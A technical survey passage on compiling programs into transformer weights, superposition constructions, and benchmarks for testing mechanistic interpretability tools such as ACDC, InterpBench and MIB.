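A Tracr network runs one program, and a longer program usually needs a larger network. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) avoids both restrictions by putting the program in the input. The input has sections for commands and memory, and a scratchpad for the calculation in progress. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction, and the output becomes the next input, much as a processor works in cycles.

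A computer with unlimited memory needs only one type of instruction, SUBLEQ, to be universal. SUBLEQ subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b, stores the result at b, and jumps to command c if the result is zero or less. Giannou and colleagues' transformer for running SUBLEQ programs has nine layers, however long the program is. They could also build 13-layer versions that invert matrices or carry out gradient descent.

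These transformers read from memory by matching addresses. Each position has an address in binary, with −1 in place of 0. With eight positions, each address has three digits, so its dot product with itself is 3 and with any other address is at most 1. A head that uses addresses as queries and keys, with a large enough multiplier, attends only to the two positions with the right address. These are the memory cell, which holds the value v, and the scratchpad pointing to it, which still holds an old value u. The head therefore returns their average, (u + v)/2, and the MLP doubles it and subtracts u to get v.

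Giannou and colleagues thought models like GPT-3 might conceivably use similar subroutines, but added that their design process has nothing in common with the way real language models are made. Lindner and colleagues called the scheme purely theoretical and were unsure how its practical requirements would compare with Tracr's. *ALTA*, a later language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr, adds loops and still translates each program into weights.

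In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wanted to show how a transformer could infer a pattern from one example in its input. For instance, given an example in which "B C V D E" becomes "D E V B C", the network should turn "F G V J K L" into "J K L V F G". The symbols are meaningless, so knowledge of language doesn't help. They write their programs as if-then rules, called productions, which two compilers in sequence turn into weights.

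Each production becomes one attention layer. Its condition might require a variable at one position to equal a variable at another, and the layer tests this by matching queries against keys. If the condition holds, the value vector copies information from one position to the other. The variables at each position include the symbol itself, the part of the input it belongs to and the slot it fills in the pattern. As in Tracr, each variable has its own subspace. Attention is even stricter than in Tracr, since each position attends to exactly one other position or to none. There are no MLPs, because the task only requires copying symbols. Smolensky and colleagues proved that such productions can express any computable function.

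They also trained three small transformers on the same task. On inputs like those in training, the best of the three got over 99.9% right. All three scored below 1% when the inputs used symbols that had appeared in training only in simple copying exercises. They had trained on patterns with one, two or four slots, and scored between 18% and 33% on patterns with seven. The compiled network got all of the first 1,000 examples of each test right.

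Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work concerns what a transformer can compute. They did not look inside the trained transformers to compare mechanisms, and they leave that comparison as a set of hypotheses for others to test. For each of the program's 29 productions, a researcher could look for a trained head with the same attention pattern, or check whether a linear transformation maps the trained network's query, key and value vectors onto the compiled ones. Another hypothesis is that all the symbols filling one slot share a common component in the residual stream.

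The test scores are already evidence against a complete match. The compiled algorithm treats all symbols alike, so a trained network that ran the same algorithm on equally good input vectors would not have failed on the rare symbols. The later layers may still work as Smolensky and colleagues propose, if training gave the rare symbols poor input vectors. Replacing those vectors with ones from common symbols would help show whether the vectors or the later layers caused the failures.

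The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (January 2026) described compilation into weights as severely limited in program size and variety of operations. By November, people were compiling programs into language models that companies had already trained. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists projects that put a processor and a file system into versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

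*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) points out that these models break several of Tracr's assumptions. They normalise the residual stream, their MLPs have no bias terms, and they encode positions differently. Normalisation multiplies everything at a position by an unknown factor λ, which can vary more than 250-fold. Sah therefore stores a known reference value r next to each number x. Both are multiplied by λ, and since λx/λr = x/r, a suitable pair of MLP layers can cancel the factor. Sah compiled circuits for six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication into two models, with three and four billion weights, without training them. The models solved 99.2% and 100% of the test problems, compared with 42% and 62% when they were instead lightly fine-tuned on 12,800 examples.

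The circuits still needed dimensions that nothing else used, as in Tracr, and the trained models had none free. Clearing some would have erased information that the models use, so Sah widened the residual stream. For arithmetic, the Qwen model needed 2,555 dimensions on top of its original 2,560.

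## Making compiled networks more like trained ones

Tracr's private dimensions and mostly zero weights make its networks an easier test for interpretability tools than trained networks are. The private dimensions also take up a lot of space. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Tracr's networks need a much wider residual stream than actual transformers usually have.

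One way to make a compiled network more like a trained one is to give it some training. But training can change what the network computes or how it represents intermediate results, and then nobody knows its algorithm any more. Another way is to design networks by hand that share neurons the way trained ones seem to, but a hand-made sharing scheme may look nothing like the one that training produces.

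### Storing more features than dimensions

The sharing in question is superposition, which also turned up among the curve detectors. Suppose a network has to store three yes-or-no features, a, b and c, in only two dimensions. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores several features by adding up their directions. It reads one back by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

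| Active features | Stored vector | Reading of a | Reading of b | Reading of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the dot products for the other two are −0.5, and the ReLU sets this interference to zero. When two are active, the readings are too low but still identify the right features. When all three are active, the features cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which means that only a few features are active at once.

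Spaces with many dimensions have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference can be much smaller than in this example. Adler and Shavit (2024) point out in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that the number of features a network can store may grow exponentially with its number of neurons.

### Compressing a Tracr network

Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to force Tracr networks into a smaller residual stream. They added a single matrix W with D rows and d columns, where D is the original number of dimensions and d the new one. Whenever a layer writes to the stream, W squeezes its D numbers into d. Whenever a layer reads from the stream, the transpose of W expands the d numbers back into D. All the other weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts W to minimise the average over inputs x of

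loss(f(x), f_W(x)) + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − h_W,ᵢ(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the compiled network's output and hᵢ(x) is the output of its layer i, while f_W and h_W,ᵢ are their counterparts in the compressed network. The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises layer outputs that differ from the compiled network's, even when the answer is right.

The program `frac_prevs`, which computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without getting any worse. Below 6, its performance suffered. Because Lindner and colleagues had a label for each original dimension, they could check what had happened to it. They did this for a version with 8 dimensions:

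- The features at the heart of the calculation (the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept dimensions to themselves.
- The tokens a, b and c disappeared. The program only needs to know that they are not x.
- The position values ended up in overlapping directions. Each place in the sequence has exactly one position, so these features are never active together, which makes them good candidates for superposition.
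- The token x and `is_x` also overlapped in part, apparently because they carry the same information.

Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not separate the useful features from the useless ones in this way.

The compressed version of the sorting program, `sort_unique`, sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Lindner and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted list. Tracr had encoded this variable as a one-hot vector, but the compressed network seemed to use a single number.

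The encoding probably includes more than a single number, though. In the last step of sorting, position i has to attend to the item whose place is i. If the stream held that place only as a number t, the attention score would have the form αt + β, with α and β depending on i. Such a score is highest at one end of the range, so the head could find only the smallest or largest item. To find the items in between, it must also use other information in the stream.

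The encoding changed even though every layer kept its hand-set weights and the loss penalised departures from the original activations. The compressed network matches the program in its outputs and perhaps in its algorithm, but not in its encoding. Anyone who used the network to test a tool against Tracr's labels could therefore mark a correct answer wrong. Lindner and colleagues call the change in encoding a setback for adding compression to the compiler, but also a chance to learn how networks naturally represent things. A later method, strict interchange intervention training, addresses the problem by training the network to respond to swapped activations as the program predicts.

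### Computing with shared neurons

Tracr's compression shares dimensions for storage, but each lookup in its MLPs still has its own neurons. A trained network that uses far more features than it has neurons would have to share neurons too. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues designed networks that do this in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024). The networks' basic task is to compute "and" for every pair of m yes-or-no inputs, at most s of which are on at once.

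The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, relu(x + y − 1), the same neuron as in the counting network and Tracr's lookup tables. With 100 inputs, that takes 4,950 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1, so that it outputs the number of active inputs in its subset, minus one. To find out whether two inputs are both on, they average the outputs of the neurons that connect to both.

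Suppose each neuron connects to each input with probability 0.1, and inputs a, b and c are on while d and e are off.

| Pair | When a neuron connected to both inputs is active | Expected average | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | always (output 1, or 2 if it also connects to c) | 1.1 | 1 |
| a, d | if it also connects to b or c | 0.2 | 0 |
| d, e | if it also connects to at least two of a, b and c | 0.03 | 0 |

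The errors come from other active inputs, and they shrink as the subsets get sparser. But sparse subsets also make it rare for a neuron to connect to both inputs of a given pair, so the network needs enough neurons for an average to be possible. With d neurons, Hänni and colleagues use a connection probability of log²m/√d, which makes the error fall roughly as 1/√d. For a fixed error, the number of neurons then only has to grow as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a single layer needs about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Deep networks need about m^(2/3), because the errors would otherwise build up, and every second layer has to clean them. (The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for the single layer too.)

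These results describe what happens as m becomes very large, and they can be uninformative at the sizes people train in experiments. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, taking the formula literally, with natural logarithms, gives a network that is hardly sparse, with each neuron connected to two thirds of the inputs.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that the first layer can have random weights if it is wide enough. One can read off the "and" of two inputs by adding the outputs of the neurons in which both inputs have weights of the same sign and subtracting the outputs of those in which the signs differ. This works because two weights of the same sign reinforce each other. Being able to read a feature off a layer is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it, since the "and" of every pair can be read off such a layer before training.

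Adler and Shavit study a slightly different task, in which the network computes only a chosen list of m′ pairs. In the part of their construction that they consider most typical of real networks, each output gets a random set of neurons. To compute "x₃ and x₆", for example, both inputs might connect to neurons 4 and 10, which each compute relu(x₃ + x₆ − 1). The sets for different outputs overlap a little, and later steps remove the resulting noise. This works best when each input is in few pairs. For inputs in many pairs, Adler and Shavit instead give each input a random set of neurons, as in Hänni and colleagues' network.

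The full construction is exact and needs on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons. Adler and Shavit also proved, essentially by counting the possible lists of m′ pairs, that no network can do much better. Specifying one list takes about m′ log m′ bits, which the weights have to hold. A layer of n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). Ignoring constant factors, a million pairs need about 4,500 neurons, while just storing a million features would take about 20. Hänni and colleagues can get below this limit when each input and output has its own dimension, so that only the neurons are in superposition.

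### Does training find these constructions?

The evidence is mixed. The most encouraging evidence for the designers comes from Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), who investigated in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* whether training ever produces anything like the output-channel scheme. They trained small MLPs, mostly with one hidden layer, on logical formulas such as "(x₃ and x₆) or (x₂ and x₄)". Then they sorted the weights into positive, negative and near zero, and looked for groups of inputs with the same pattern across neurons.

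Adler and colleagues found such patterns much more often than chance would produce, and watched them emerge gradually during training. For some networks, they could work out the whole formula from the weights alone. The trained neurons computed relu(x + y − b), like the designed ones, but with thresholds b that were not exactly 1. As the formulas grew, the patterns became harder to fit into the available neurons, and both the patterns and the accuracy broke down. The researchers saw no sign of a different method replacing them. The construction therefore seems to be more than a convenient description, because its limits help explain when the trained networks fail.

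However, training on Hänni and colleagues' task produced a different solution. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a hidden layer and a linear readout to compute "and" for every pair of 100 inputs. In the main setup, three inputs were on at a time and the hidden layer had 1,000 neurons. Each trained neuron used only two different weights, one positive and one negative, scattered over the inputs in no visible pattern. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

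For any two inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes, depending on which weight each input gets. With a bias of 0.05, and leaving out the noise from other inputs, they produce these activations:

| Class of neuron | Weights on the two inputs | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1, then −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
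| B2 | −0.25, then 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | both −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: four times (A − B1 − B2 + C) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network computed each "and" by adding and subtracting the outputs of all its neurons, so every neuron contributed to every output and none computed "and" by itself. It used this scheme even when it had enough neurons for each pair to have its own.

Newgas estimates that the dense network has smaller errors when few inputs are active, because it averages over more neurons. The variance of its error scales as s²/d, compared with roughly s/√d for the sparse design. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation out. Hänni and colleagues chose sparse connections largely because they make it easier to prove that the errors stay small, but ease of proof doesn't affect what gradient descent learns.

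Hänni and colleagues had roughly described the trained network's mechanism in their other result, a remark about untrained networks with random weights. In both cases, the readout adds neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern appeared, and the two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor.

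The two experiments don't contradict each other. Adler and colleagues' formulas use particular combinations of inputs, while Newgas's task uses every pair, so each input feeds 99 outputs. Channels that belong to outputs suit Adler and colleagues' formulas much better than Newgas's task.

Another apparent example of computation in superposition is probably not one. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a toy model that seemed to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Its average loss per input was below 0.0833, the loss of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) attributes this advantage to an unintended feature of the set-up.

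Braun and colleagues' network was meant to output x + relu(x). Its residual stream was supposed to carry x to the output unchanged, leaving the neurons to add relu(x). But the stream stored the inputs in random directions that were not quite at right angles, so what arrived was x − Mx, where M is a matrix of small interference terms. The neurons therefore had to produce

relu(x) + Mx

and they could lower the loss by working on the second part. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the trained network no longer beat the simple one on sparse inputs. Making M larger improved the loss, up to a point. A network trained with M and then fine-tuned without it went straight back to the simple network's loss, so M was not just helping training to find a good solution.

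Bhagat and colleagues then tested their explanation by setting weights by hand. They derived a network from M alone that beat the simple one and whose loss varied with the size of M in a similar way. But its loss stayed above the trained network's, and its weights were less sparse, so the explanation is incomplete. They did better with networks trained on inputs that were often active. They guessed that half the inputs get a neuron each in these networks and that the network approximates the rest by a constant offset. A hand-coded network built on this guess matched or beat the trained ones.

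### Compiling one part and training the rest

All these designers specify the whole network. Cajal, a programming language introduced in *Compiling to linear neurons* (Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues, 2025), lets the programmer leave parts of the network for gradient descent to learn. It represents "true" as the vector (1, 0) and "false" as (0, 1), and compiles functions into matrices, so "not" becomes the matrix that swaps the two entries. Cajal requires a program to use each variable exactly once, which guarantees that the result is linear.

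Linearity also tells the compiler what to do with values that are neither true nor false. If a trained network supplies the condition (p, q), then "if condition then u else v" becomes

p·u + q·v

This selects one branch when the condition is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and blends the two branches otherwise. Because the blend changes smoothly, gradient descent can train the networks that supply p, q and the branches.

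Velez-Ginorio and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. The task was to return any image of a 1 unchanged and turn any other image into a 1. They compiled the conditional, fixed the "unchanged" branch by hand, and left two small networks to be learned, one to recognise a 1 and one to draw it. An ordinary network with the same number of trainable weights, 627,200, learned to output the same image of a 1 for every input. The partly compiled network first copied every image, then copied none, and then slowly learned to return near-perfect copies of only the 1s.

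The known structure also helped Velez-Ginorio and colleagues find a bug. The network failed on one badly written 1 that resembled a 2. They looked at the condition and found that the network was treating the image as "not a 1". When they changed the condition by hand, the network gave the right output. They then added a training penalty for errors in the condition, which fixed the problem. In an ordinary network, they would first have had to find the condition, if it existed at all.

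A second task gives some idea of how much of the benefit comes from the program itself. The network had to say whether two digits were both even or both odd. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues replaced the compiled conditional with a random, trainable matrix of the same shape. This version learned slightly less well than the compiled ones but better than an ordinary network, so some of the gain came just from having separate parts with the right inputs and outputs.

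*Compiling to recurrent neurons* (2025) adds loops to Cajal, and *Compiling to transformers*, a 2026 conference paper, extends the language to attention heads. Unlike Tracr, which can only compile complete programs, Cajal can compile a fragment, such as one that reverses a sequence under some condition, into an attention head of a transformer. During training by gradient descent, the transformers learned to use the fragment, which gives interpretability researchers a partial ground truth inside a trained network.

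That ground truth holds only as far as the network uses the compiled part as intended. In the digit program, for example, nothing forces the learned condition to mean "this is a 1". Early in training it plainly didn't, and the drawing network could in principle have learned to copy 1s by itself. A tool's testers would first need to check how the network uses the compiled part, for example by changing the condition and watching the output, as in the debugging example.

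### Keeping a trained network near its algorithm

A designer can also set every weight by hand and then let training adjust them all. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that ordinary training tends to destroy the meaning of such weights. The architecture may still suggest the original algorithm, but the trained weights may no longer implement it. The researchers call this mismatch the "algorithmic alignment gap".

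Their test case is a convolutional network that classifies textures. Its initial weights implement the scattering transform, an existing method from signal processing. The transform passes an image through a bank of wavelets, which are small striped filters much like the Gabor filters in InceptionV1. It then takes the absolute value of the results, sometimes repeats both steps, and averages over the image. The averages describe the texture without recording where each detail was. A trained linear layer then predicts the category.

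To let the network adapt without losing its meaning, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

λ‖Θ − Θ₀‖²

where Θ₀ is the list of hand-set weights, Θ the current weights, and λ the strength of the pull back towards the start. They also prove, under a stability condition, that staying near Θ₀ limits how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. The limit on this gap grows in proportion to the distance travelled and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples.

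On a dataset of textures in everyday photographs, the test accuracies were as follows:

| Network | Trained on 10% of the data | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 11.1% | 34.1% |
| Hand-set filters, never adjusted | 17.2% | 35.4% |
| Hand-set filters, then trained freely (λ = 0) | 19.3% | 43.3% |
| Hand-set filters, trained with a strong pull (λ = 1) | 19.1% | 40.8% |

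Starting from the algorithm clearly helped. The strong pull barely reduced performance when data were scarce, but reduced it by 2.5 percentage points when they were plentiful. On a materials dataset, the least texture-like of the four tested, a rival design with trainable layers between fixed wavelets overtook the adjusted network as the data increased.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the trained filters were still wavelets. They tested whether each filter's values averaged to zero, as a wavelet's must, and measured how far the filter was from the best-fitting wavelet of the original type. Filters trained from random weights failed both checks, but those that started as wavelets mostly stayed close to being wavelets. With λ = 1, their angles, stripe widths and sizes hardly changed, while with λ = 0 they changed substantially on three of the four datasets. The worst filters drifted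 further as the training set grew, and the penalty limited this drift.

Ordinary training eroded the hand-set structure here more than it destroyed it. Even with no penalty, the typical filter still looked roughly like a wavelet, so the gap seems less drastic than its name suggests. But the shape of the filters is only part of the algorithm. The original transform treats each colour channel separately, and training allowed the network to mix them. A network could keep every filter recognisable and still combine their outputs in a way the scattering transform never does. The compressed sorting network is a similar case, because its layers' own weights had not changed.

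## Testing interpretability tools on networks whose algorithm is known

Tracr's designers hoped its networks would serve as test cases for interpretability tools. Researchers have most often tested circuit finders this way. These tools search a network for the parts and connections that carry out a task. For a compiled network, the compiler supplies the correct circuit, so researchers can compare the tool's result with it.

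### How to score a circuit finder

Circuit finders treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. Each node has an edge to every node in later layers, because those layers can read what it adds to the residual stream. Even GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,000 edges.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which tries to remove these edges one at a time. It needs pairs of inputs. GPT-2 continues the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The partner sentence has a year ending in 01, which rules out hardly any continuation. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. For each edge, it replaces the activation that the edge carries with the one from the partner sentence,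 and removes the edge for good if

D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

Here G is the full network, H is the part that remains so far, D measures how much their outputs differ, and τ is a threshold the user chooses. Each step is an interchange intervention on a single connection. On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

If the circuit is known, we can count a tool's mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of the circuit's edges that the tool keeps, and the false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it keeps. Suppose the circuit has 4 edges and the network has 10 others. With a high threshold, the tool might keep 2 of the 4 and none of the 10, which gives rates of 50% and 0%. With a lower threshold, it might keep all 4 but 5 of the 10, which gives 100% and 50%. Plotting these pairs for many thresholds produces the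 ROC curve. The area under it is 1 if the tool ranks every true edge above every false one, and about 0.5 if it ranks them at random.

### When the answer key is the problem

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they had adapted to the task. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which nodes it can switch off without changing the output. Head importance scoring estimates the effect of each node from gradients. The test cases were two Tracr networks and three circuits that people had found in trained transformers. These are the areas under the ROC curve for edges:

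| Task | Source of the reference circuit | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far (Tracr) | compiler | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reversing a list (Tracr) | compiler | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Completing a year (GPT-2 Small) | people | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Completing a sentence with a name (GPT-2 Small) | people | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Completing a code comment (a smaller transformer) | people | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

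(The paper's text credits ACDC with the best result on reversal, but its table does not. Conmy and colleagues also join the measured points pessimistically, so an area below 0.5 need not mean that a tool did worse than guessing.)

The tools did better on trained transformers than on the tiny compiled ones, which is odd if compiled networks are easier to analyze. When Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from another input, ACDC recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

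Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) worked out why in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The program for the fraction of x's is `frac_prevs`, whose second attention layer finds the earlier positions by comparing `indices`, which it reads directly from the input. The third letter has index 2 in every input, so swapping in the activation from another input changes nothing, and ACDC removes the edge that carries the indices. Zeroing the activation erases the positions, so the head can no longer select the earlier letters. The answer key included the edge because it listed what matters under zeroing, while the tools tested for what matters under swapping. Miller and colleagues changed the key to list what matters under swapping, and applied the other two methods to edges instead of nodes. All three methods then scored perfectly on both networks.

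Even someone who knows the algorithm completely can't say what the circuit is without deciding whether working out the positions is part of the task. Experimenters make that decision implicitly when they choose between zeroing and swapping. The same problem arises with trained networks. In the name task in the table, known as indirect object identification, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The circuit found for this task in GPT-2 reportedly recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues tried other reasonable ways of removing everything outside that circuit and got figures from below 0% to well above 100%.

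### Networks trained to follow a program

Even when a compiled network's algorithm is known, its weights can still be unrealistic. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *INTERPBENCH* that Tracr's weights, which are mostly zero, are too unrealistic for tuning a circuit finder. Lindner and colleagues' compression doesn't fix this, because parts of the network that were entirely zero stay that way.

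InterpBench is a collection of networks trained by gradient descent to follow a known program. It builds on interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. The designer assigns each step of the program to a part of the network. During training, the value of a step is replaced with its value on another input, in both the program and the network, and any difference between their outputs is penalised.

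Take the program that sorts 30, 10, 20 by first computing their places, which are 2, 0 and 1. For the input 10, 20, 30 the places are 0, 1 and 2. If the program runs on the first list with the places from the second, it leaves the numbers where they were and outputs 30, 10, 20. The new network has to make the same mistake when the part assigned to the places takes its activations from the second list. A network that sorted in some other way would be unlikely to do so. The loss is

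Σ Loss(swap(M_H, b, s, V_H), swap(M_L, b, s, Π(V_H)))

M_H is the program, M_L is the network, and Π(V_H) is the part of the network assigned to the variable V_H. The sum runs over pairs of inputs b and s. For each pair, V_H takes its value from s while the rest of the computation uses b.

This loss never touches the parts that have no assigned role. Gupta and colleagues show the danger with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which is meant to belong to the circuit. For instance, the nodes might compute

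A = 3x, B = x + 2, C = −x

and the network might add them up. Only A has an assigned role. The sum is always 3x + 2. If A takes its value from another input s, the output is 3s + (x + 2) − x = 3s + 2, exactly as the program predicts. The network passes every test that interchange intervention training applies, yet B and C both depend on the input. With x = 1, the right output is 5, but if B takes its value from x = 5, the output becomes 3 + 7 − 1 = 9. A circuit finder that reported B and C would be right, and the answer key would mark it wrong.

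Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the parts without a role, and penalise any change in the answer:

Σ Loss(y_b, swap(M_L, b, s, V_L))

Here y_b is the correct output for b, and V_L is a part outside the circuit. This is the strictness loss, and the whole method is called strict interchange intervention training. A third loss term rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped. The example network now has to change, perhaps to A = 3x, B = 2 and C = 0. B still contributes to the output, which the strictness loss allows as long as the contribution is constant.

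Of the 86 networks in InterpBench, 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the name circuit from GPT-2. Tracr usually produces one or two attention heads per layer, but Gupta and colleagues gave the networks up to four, so some heads have no role and a tool can wrongly pick them. On the validation data, the 16 networks in their main tests scored 100% on both kinds of swap.

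The programs for 59 of the networks come from *TracrBench*, in which Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) collected 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. They hoped language models would write most of the programs, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 right, even with 20 examples in the prompt and five attempts at each. That limit is probably out of date, since Mehta and colleagues' agents now write transformer weights directly. A more lasting weakness is that many of the TracrBench programs in InterpBench only apply a function to each element, such as cubing it or taking its cosine. Tracr can do this with a single lookup table, which leaves little circuit to find.

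Each of these networks also performs only one task. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso addressed this in a 2024 post on "polysemantic" benchmarks, which put several known circuits into one network. Gupta and colleagues adopted the post's training changes for the 69 networks they added after the main tests. One change was to add up the three losses before adjusting the weights, which made training more stable. A related improvement was to swap a random half of the unassigned parts at once, because when only one part is swapped at a time, another can learn to act as its backup.

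### Do the networks contain the circuits they should?

Parts outside the circuit seem to have little effect on the output when swapped. In the 16 main networks, swapping one never changed more than 9% of the outputs, and usually changed none. Replacing its activation with the average over many inputs gave much the same result. When training omitted the strictness loss, several parts outside the circuit had large effects.

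The results were less reassuring when Gupta and colleagues set parts outside each network's circuit to zero. In a network that computes the fraction of opening brackets so far minus the fraction of closing brackets, half of these parts changed at least 75% of the outputs. In the network for `frac_prevs`, one part changed 43%. The figures for the other networks stayed below about 11%.

In the 3x + 2 example, the constant node B carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero turns 3x + 2 into 3x. Gupta and colleagues point out that many researchers already consider zeroing unreliable, though they accept that their circuits may be "not entirely true".

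Averaging all the parts outside the listed circuit at once also hurt accuracy in some networks. The network for `frac_prevs` then got none of its answers within 0.05 of the right value and 84% within 0.25, a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. Networks that choose between categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The listed circuit therefore can't always produce the right answers by itself, as a circuit in a language model is usually required to do. This doesn't prove that the outside parts contribute to the computation, because removing so many can push the activations far from any that occurred in training.

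Gupta and colleagues checked the realism of the InterpBench networks in three ways. First, they compared the weights of one MLP matrix across networks for `frac_prevs`. The distribution for the InterpBench network was much closer to that of an ordinarily trained network (a divergence of 0.16) than Tracr's was (6.87). This is weak evidence, since shuffling a matrix at random would leave its distribution unchanged. Second, they ran ACDC on all three kinds of network and measured how accuracy fell as ACDC rejected more parts. Accuracy in the InterpBench networks had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy in ordinary ones, compared with 0.57 for Tracr. Third, they found that the InterpBench circuits were usually harder to recover with ACDC than Tracr's. The last two checks depend on ACDC, one of the tools the benchmark is supposed to evaluate.

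*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests a tool that decides whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting. They then used the InterpBench technique to make 100 variants of each. The tool's similarity score was high for variants of the same transformer, averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The tool therefore detected a difference that comparing outputs could not reveal. Cajal's compiled fragments also provide known algorithms to test against, but only in parts of networks that are otherwise trained freely.

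### Which tools did best

Besides ACDC and subnetwork probing, Gupta and colleagues tested attribution patching. ACDC has to run the network again for every edge, whereas attribution patching estimates the effects of all swaps at once. If a is an activation, a′ its value on the partner input, and F the measure of the output, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a

This assumes that F changes at a constant rate between a and a′. Suppose that F = relu(a − 1), a = 0 and a′ = 3. The swap raises F from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points along the path from a to a′. In this case the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the path, so the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is right.

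The results for the 16 main networks, each compared with ACDC, were as follows:

| Tool | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The middle column gives the effect size, which is the probability that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen network beats the other tool's score on another. A value of 0.5 means no difference. ACDC clearly beat the node version of subnetwork probing, which the earlier comparison could not establish with only five circuits. Its lead over the edge version was statistically significant but tiny. (The paper names a test for unpaired samples, but the p-values are from a test that compares the tools network by network, which explains how such a small lead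 can be significant.) ACDC and integrated gradients were statistically indistinguishable.

Part of this ranking may come from how InterpBench trains its networks. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap gave the right answer. A network with almost no loss sits in a flat region, where the local slope is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching rely on gradients, while ACDC makes the actual swap. Integrated gradients did well anyway, perhaps because it also samples the slope away from the flat region.

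### Do the rankings hold on language models?

The best place to check is *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which puts interpretability methods on a common scale. It scores circuit finders on four language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. It also includes one network that Mueller and colleagues trained, following InterpBench, to have a known circuit for the name task.

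Nobody knows the true circuits of the language models, so MIB measures whether a circuit behaves like the whole model. If m is the model's preference for the right answer over the partner input's answer, the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

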